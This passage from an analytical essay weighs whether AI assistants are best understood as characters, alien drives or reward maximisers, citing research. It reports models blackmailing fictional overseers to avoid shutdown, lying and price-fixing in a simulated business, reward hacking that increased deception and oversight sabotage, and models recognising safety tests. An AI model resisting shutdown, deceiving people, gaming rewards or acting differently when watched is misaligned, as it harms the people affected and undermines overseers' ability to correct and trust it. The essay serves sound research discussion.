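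Some of this evidence supports the persona model at least as well. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that claim to feel hunger or mention an ex-wife as signs of an inhuman psychology, but Marks and colleagues cite very similar behaviour as a sign that models are imitating humans. The persona model seems better here, because people do talk about hunger and ex-wives, whereas an alien drive could have produced almost anything. Yudkowsky and Soares have better examples in the gibberish that models sometimes produce when they talk to each other, and in GPT-5's tendency to write bad prose that other models call delightful, since no familiar human character behaves like that. They don't claim to know what the drives are, which is reasonable given how little anyone understands about these networks, but this means their theory predicts surprises without predicting much about what they will be.

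Marks and colleagues take the possibility seriously. In one extreme view, the network has goals of its own and plays the assistant only while that serves them. They call this the "shoggoth" view, after a tentacled monster often drawn wearing a smiling mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In an intermediate view, a simple "router" chooses which character to play.

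A router could mislead people even if every character it chose between were honest. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever somebody mentions the Olympics. Bob would truthfully say he knew nothing about them, and Alice would never have to lie. Somebody who checked both characters for honesty would still wrongly conclude that the system was honest.

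One experiment suggests that the assistant's preferences can affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in a user's voice, saying that a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the one that led to the poisoning 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the assistant's character may influence everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues say this doesn't settle the matter, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory covers.

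### Will more training wear the character away?

Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level purely by reinforcement learning, which means trying things and being rewarded for good results. They had no human examples to copy, so a character from human writing can't be directing their play. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning on language models than they once did, and some people expect this to make the models more like maximisers. The assistant character might gradually stop influencing what the model does. Or it might survive in a distorted form, still describing itself as honest but counting whatever earned a reward as honest.

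Marks and colleagues give two reasons why this might not happen. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities the base model already has. Training may also adapt an existing character more easily than it builds a new source of goals, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They admit that both reasons could weaken as post-training grows, especially if developers train models on work that no human-like character does, such as running hundreds of scattered factories directly from sensor readings. Their impression, which is not based on a measurement, is that the persona model did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a lot.

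### Comparing the forecasts

None of these views is exact. The table gives what each most naturally predicts in three cases.

| Case | The assistant is a character | Strange drives lie beneath it | Training has made a maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new task | It acts as that character would, within the model's abilities | It usually helps, but may act bizarrely in unfamiliar conditions | It does whatever best serves its goal |
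| A threatened shutdown | Its response depends on the character and on what kind of story it seems to be in | It may accept shutdown in ordinary conditions and take extreme steps under pressure | It resists whenever that serves its goal, and hides this if it can |
| More training on outcomes | The effect depends on what the rewarded behaviour suggests about the character | Its manners improve, but its drives remain strange | It pursues its goal more consistently and seeks power more widely |

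Behaviour on new tasks has not shown very clearly whether treating an AI assistant as a character predicts it better than treating it as a maximiser. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. Both a profit maximiser and a ruthless businessman would do that. Zhou and Ackerman's result is more informative. They found that models often did better work after a plea, but not for prizes the models ranked highly, which fits a conscientious employee better than a maximiser.

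The shutdown experiments fit a character slightly better than a maximiser. Amodei reports that Claude sometimes, but not always, blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown, and that other companies' models often did the same. Hoscilowicz found that a short addition to the prompt could make one model drop nearly all its strategies for survival, which also counts against a fixed goal. The scenarios read like thrillers about AI, so the models may have been acting out the plot, though doing so could still harm a real person. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a more capable model would be better at choosing when to resist.

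Experiments have told us most about the case of more training on outcomes. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions too. Each reward was only a number, so it carried much less information than a written example. The researchers suggest that the training may have brought out a character the model had already learned, and in some of its private reasoning the model described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. Anthropic's experiment with permission to cheat also supports this explanation. The result depended on whether the instructions called cheating forbidden or welcome, which should have made little difference if rewards alone determined the model's goals.

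But learning to cheat may not always change a model's whole character. When Wang and colleagues trained models to exploit faulty tests in real programming tasks, the models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. These experiments also used little training compared with what companies now give their best agents, so they can't show whether a character would persist through much more of it.

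Further tests will be harder to interpret if models know they are being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety evaluations as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal activity to make it treat an evaluation as a real situation, it behaved worse. A well-behaved character, an alien with strange drives and a maximiser hiding its goal could all pass a test they recognised.
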